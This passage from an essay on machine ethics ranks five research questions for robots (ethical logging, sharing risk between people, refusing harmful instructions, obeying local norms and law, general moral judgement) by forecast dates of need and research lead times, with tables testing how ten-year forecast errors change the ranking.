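Nearsightedness is mostly a problem for the distant questions. Ord applied his nine-tenths discount to a risk he placed 25 to 35 years away, whereas people can already observe robotaxis. His worry about duplicating other people's work also applies to present-day questions. Companies will pay to stop their cars crashing, because crashes lose them customers, but they have much less reason to study whether cyclists bear too much of the remaining risk.

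### Five questions for machine ethics

Research should therefore start with logging, followed by sharing risk between people, refusing harmful instructions, obeying local norms and law, and general moral judgement. A regulator would put obeying the law first, because it mostly needs enforcement rather than research.

**Ethical risk assessment and logging.** Both have been needed since robots first acted among people without anyone approving each decision. Risk assessment needs hardly any research, because BSI (2023) provides guidance that a company can use within weeks. Logging is less advanced. Charisi and colleagues describe a 2017 proposal by Winfield and Jirotka for an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots that would also store the internal states of a robot's ethical software. It would need its own industry standard and rules for certifying, fitting and maintaining it.

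*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) outlined what such a recorder should store for a social robot, including the robot's position, the commands to its motors and its high-level decisions, but left the technical specification for later. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) then presented a draft open standard. Getting from proposal to draft took five years, and an agreed standard could take another two to five.

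Logging should be researched first because the other questions, such as how many instructions robots wrongly obey and how a fleet divides risk, can't be answered without records. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) reports that the EU has removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. The article describes a hypothetical forklift truck whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. Researchers who want robots to keep such records have less than two years before that deadline to propose a workable format.

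**How to share risk between people** is the most overdue of the five questions. A robot faces it once it can choose its own speed and path near several people, as robotaxis already do. The lead time is probably nine to 21 years, as for other disputed judgements, because people have to agree on what is fair.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) also use "machine ethics" to mean this question in their influential research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2015. They list machine ethics among their short-term priorities, as part of research on law and ethics. They ask how an autonomous vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost. They also ask how experts should involve the public, and whether national standards should govern such choices. An open letter based on the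 agenda collected more than 8,000 signatures.

Russell and his colleagues were right about the timing. Fully driverless taxis opened to the public five years later, which was less than the lead time. But the entry covers only trade-offs by vehicles. It doesn't mention care robots or machines that reason about morality in general, so it doesn't support treating the whole field as short-term.

Some of the work could go faster than the rest. A regulator could require companies to publish how close their cars pass to cyclists and lorries, even if nobody has agreed on the right distance yet. This would need good logs and perhaps two or three years, and it would give the public actual distances to debate.

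Robots will need to **refuse harmful instructions** once those on general sale can carry out open-ended spoken requests. In the worked example, the chance of reaching that point is 10% by the end of 2029, 50% by 2034 and 90% by 2046, which is a reasonable guess between the most hopeful and the most sceptical forecasts of household robots. The harms are familiar but the robots are new, so the lead time is about six to ten years. If work starts today, the chance of being late is between 34% and 57%.

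There is very little robotics research to build on. Briggs and Scheutz built the laboratory robot that could refuse an instruction, but Winfield and colleagues considered it closer to an implicit ethical agent than an explicit one, because it was only meant to avoid bad outcomes for itself. Protecting other people is harder, because the robot has to detect who is nearby and assess how vulnerable they are. Winfield and colleagues point out that the same event is riskier for a frail person than a fit one, and that a nurse's presence also changes the risk. The time of year can matter too, since turning the heating off is harmless in June but could kill an old woman in January.

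Software companies are already training their models to refuse harmful requests, so robotics researchers can leave much of the work on harmful wording to them. The researchers need to study how a robot can recognise harm that depends on its physical surroundings. They can start now, using cameras and actors in a mock kitchen.

Any robot that moves through streets or homes without a driver needs to **obey local norms and law**. On the roads the date has passed, and the lead time for a clear rule is only two to three years. Researchers have little to discover about stopping for a school bus, but a company that expands abroad has to find out which rules change. Britain, for example, has no equivalent of the Texas law on stopping for school buses.

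Robot behaviour in homes needs more research because most household rules are unwritten. One family may expect a robot to knock before entering a bedroom, and another may want it to check on a sick grandmother without waking her. This question comes fourth because its dates and lead time are about the same as for refusing instructions, but a robot that fails to knock does less damage than one that obeys a dangerous order.

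A robot needs **general moral judgement** if it has to act alone in situations that no rule covers. The expert panel's forecasts imply an even chance of human-level AI by the late 2050s, which is a rough guide to when robots might have to do this. Ord's range for transformative AI is wider, with a much earlier median of 2038 and an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now.

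Nobody knows the lead time, but it is probably at least 21 years, the top of the range for disputed judgements. On the panel's figures, a method that takes 21 years has about a 36% chance of being late even if work starts today. That is as high as the lower figure for refusing instructions, so a distant date is a poor reason to do nothing.

The better reason for restraint is that researchers can't yet describe what a successful method would look like, so most of what they tried would probably turn out to be the wrong thing. It therefore makes sense to follow Ord's advice to train people, work out which problems matter, and do enough specific research to guide those choices. Russell and colleagues argue that, for advanced AI in general, a modest investment makes sense even if the chance of needing it is small, as with home insurance. A few small research groups would be a sensible investment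 of this kind.

| Research priority | Question | Dates of need | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk assessment and logging | Already passed | Weeks for an assessment, 2 to 5 years for a logging standard |
| 2 | Sharing risk between people | Already passed on roads | 9 to 21 years |
| 3 | Refusing harmful instructions | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2034, 90% by 2046 | 6 to 10 years |
| 4 | Obeying local norms and law | Already passed on roads; in homes, as for refusing instructions | 2 to 3 years on roads, 6 to 10 in homes |
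| 5 | General moral judgement | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 | At least 21 years |

### If the forecasts are ten years wrong

A ten-year error in the forecast can't affect the first two priorities, or the law on roads, because the robots they concern are already in use. The other questions depend on forecasts. The table gives the chance that a method will be late if work starts today. It treats any date that would fall in the past as today, and uses a lead time of 21 years for general moral judgement.

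| Question | Robots ten years sooner | As forecast | Robots ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful instructions | 77–90% | 34–57% | 0% |
| General moral judgement | About 50% | 36% | 18% |

A ten-year error in the date matters much less for research on general moral judgement than for research on refusing instructions, although people usually think the timing of general moral judgement depends most on guesses about the future. Its estimated dates already span most of a century. If robots come ten years sooner, general moral judgement deserves more money but should still be researched last, because researchers would be no clearer about how to spend the money.

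Refusing harmful instructions could move up or down the ranking, depending on when capable home robots arrive. If they arrive ten years later than expected, it drops to fourth, below obeying the law on roads, and researchers could wait another three to seven years while keeping the chance of being late to 10%. If they arrive ten years sooner, it ties with sharing risk for second place, and the research will almost certainly not be ready. Makers would then have to limit what the first home robots can do, for instance by making them too weak to lift a person or by blocking them from using knives and cookers.

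Funders can start before settling which forecast is right. They could pay for the mock-kitchen experiments now, since these are fairly cheap, and delay large trials in real homes until robots can do several chores there without a remote operator. If robots still can't do this by 2032, funders could move some of the money to research on sharing risk on the roads.
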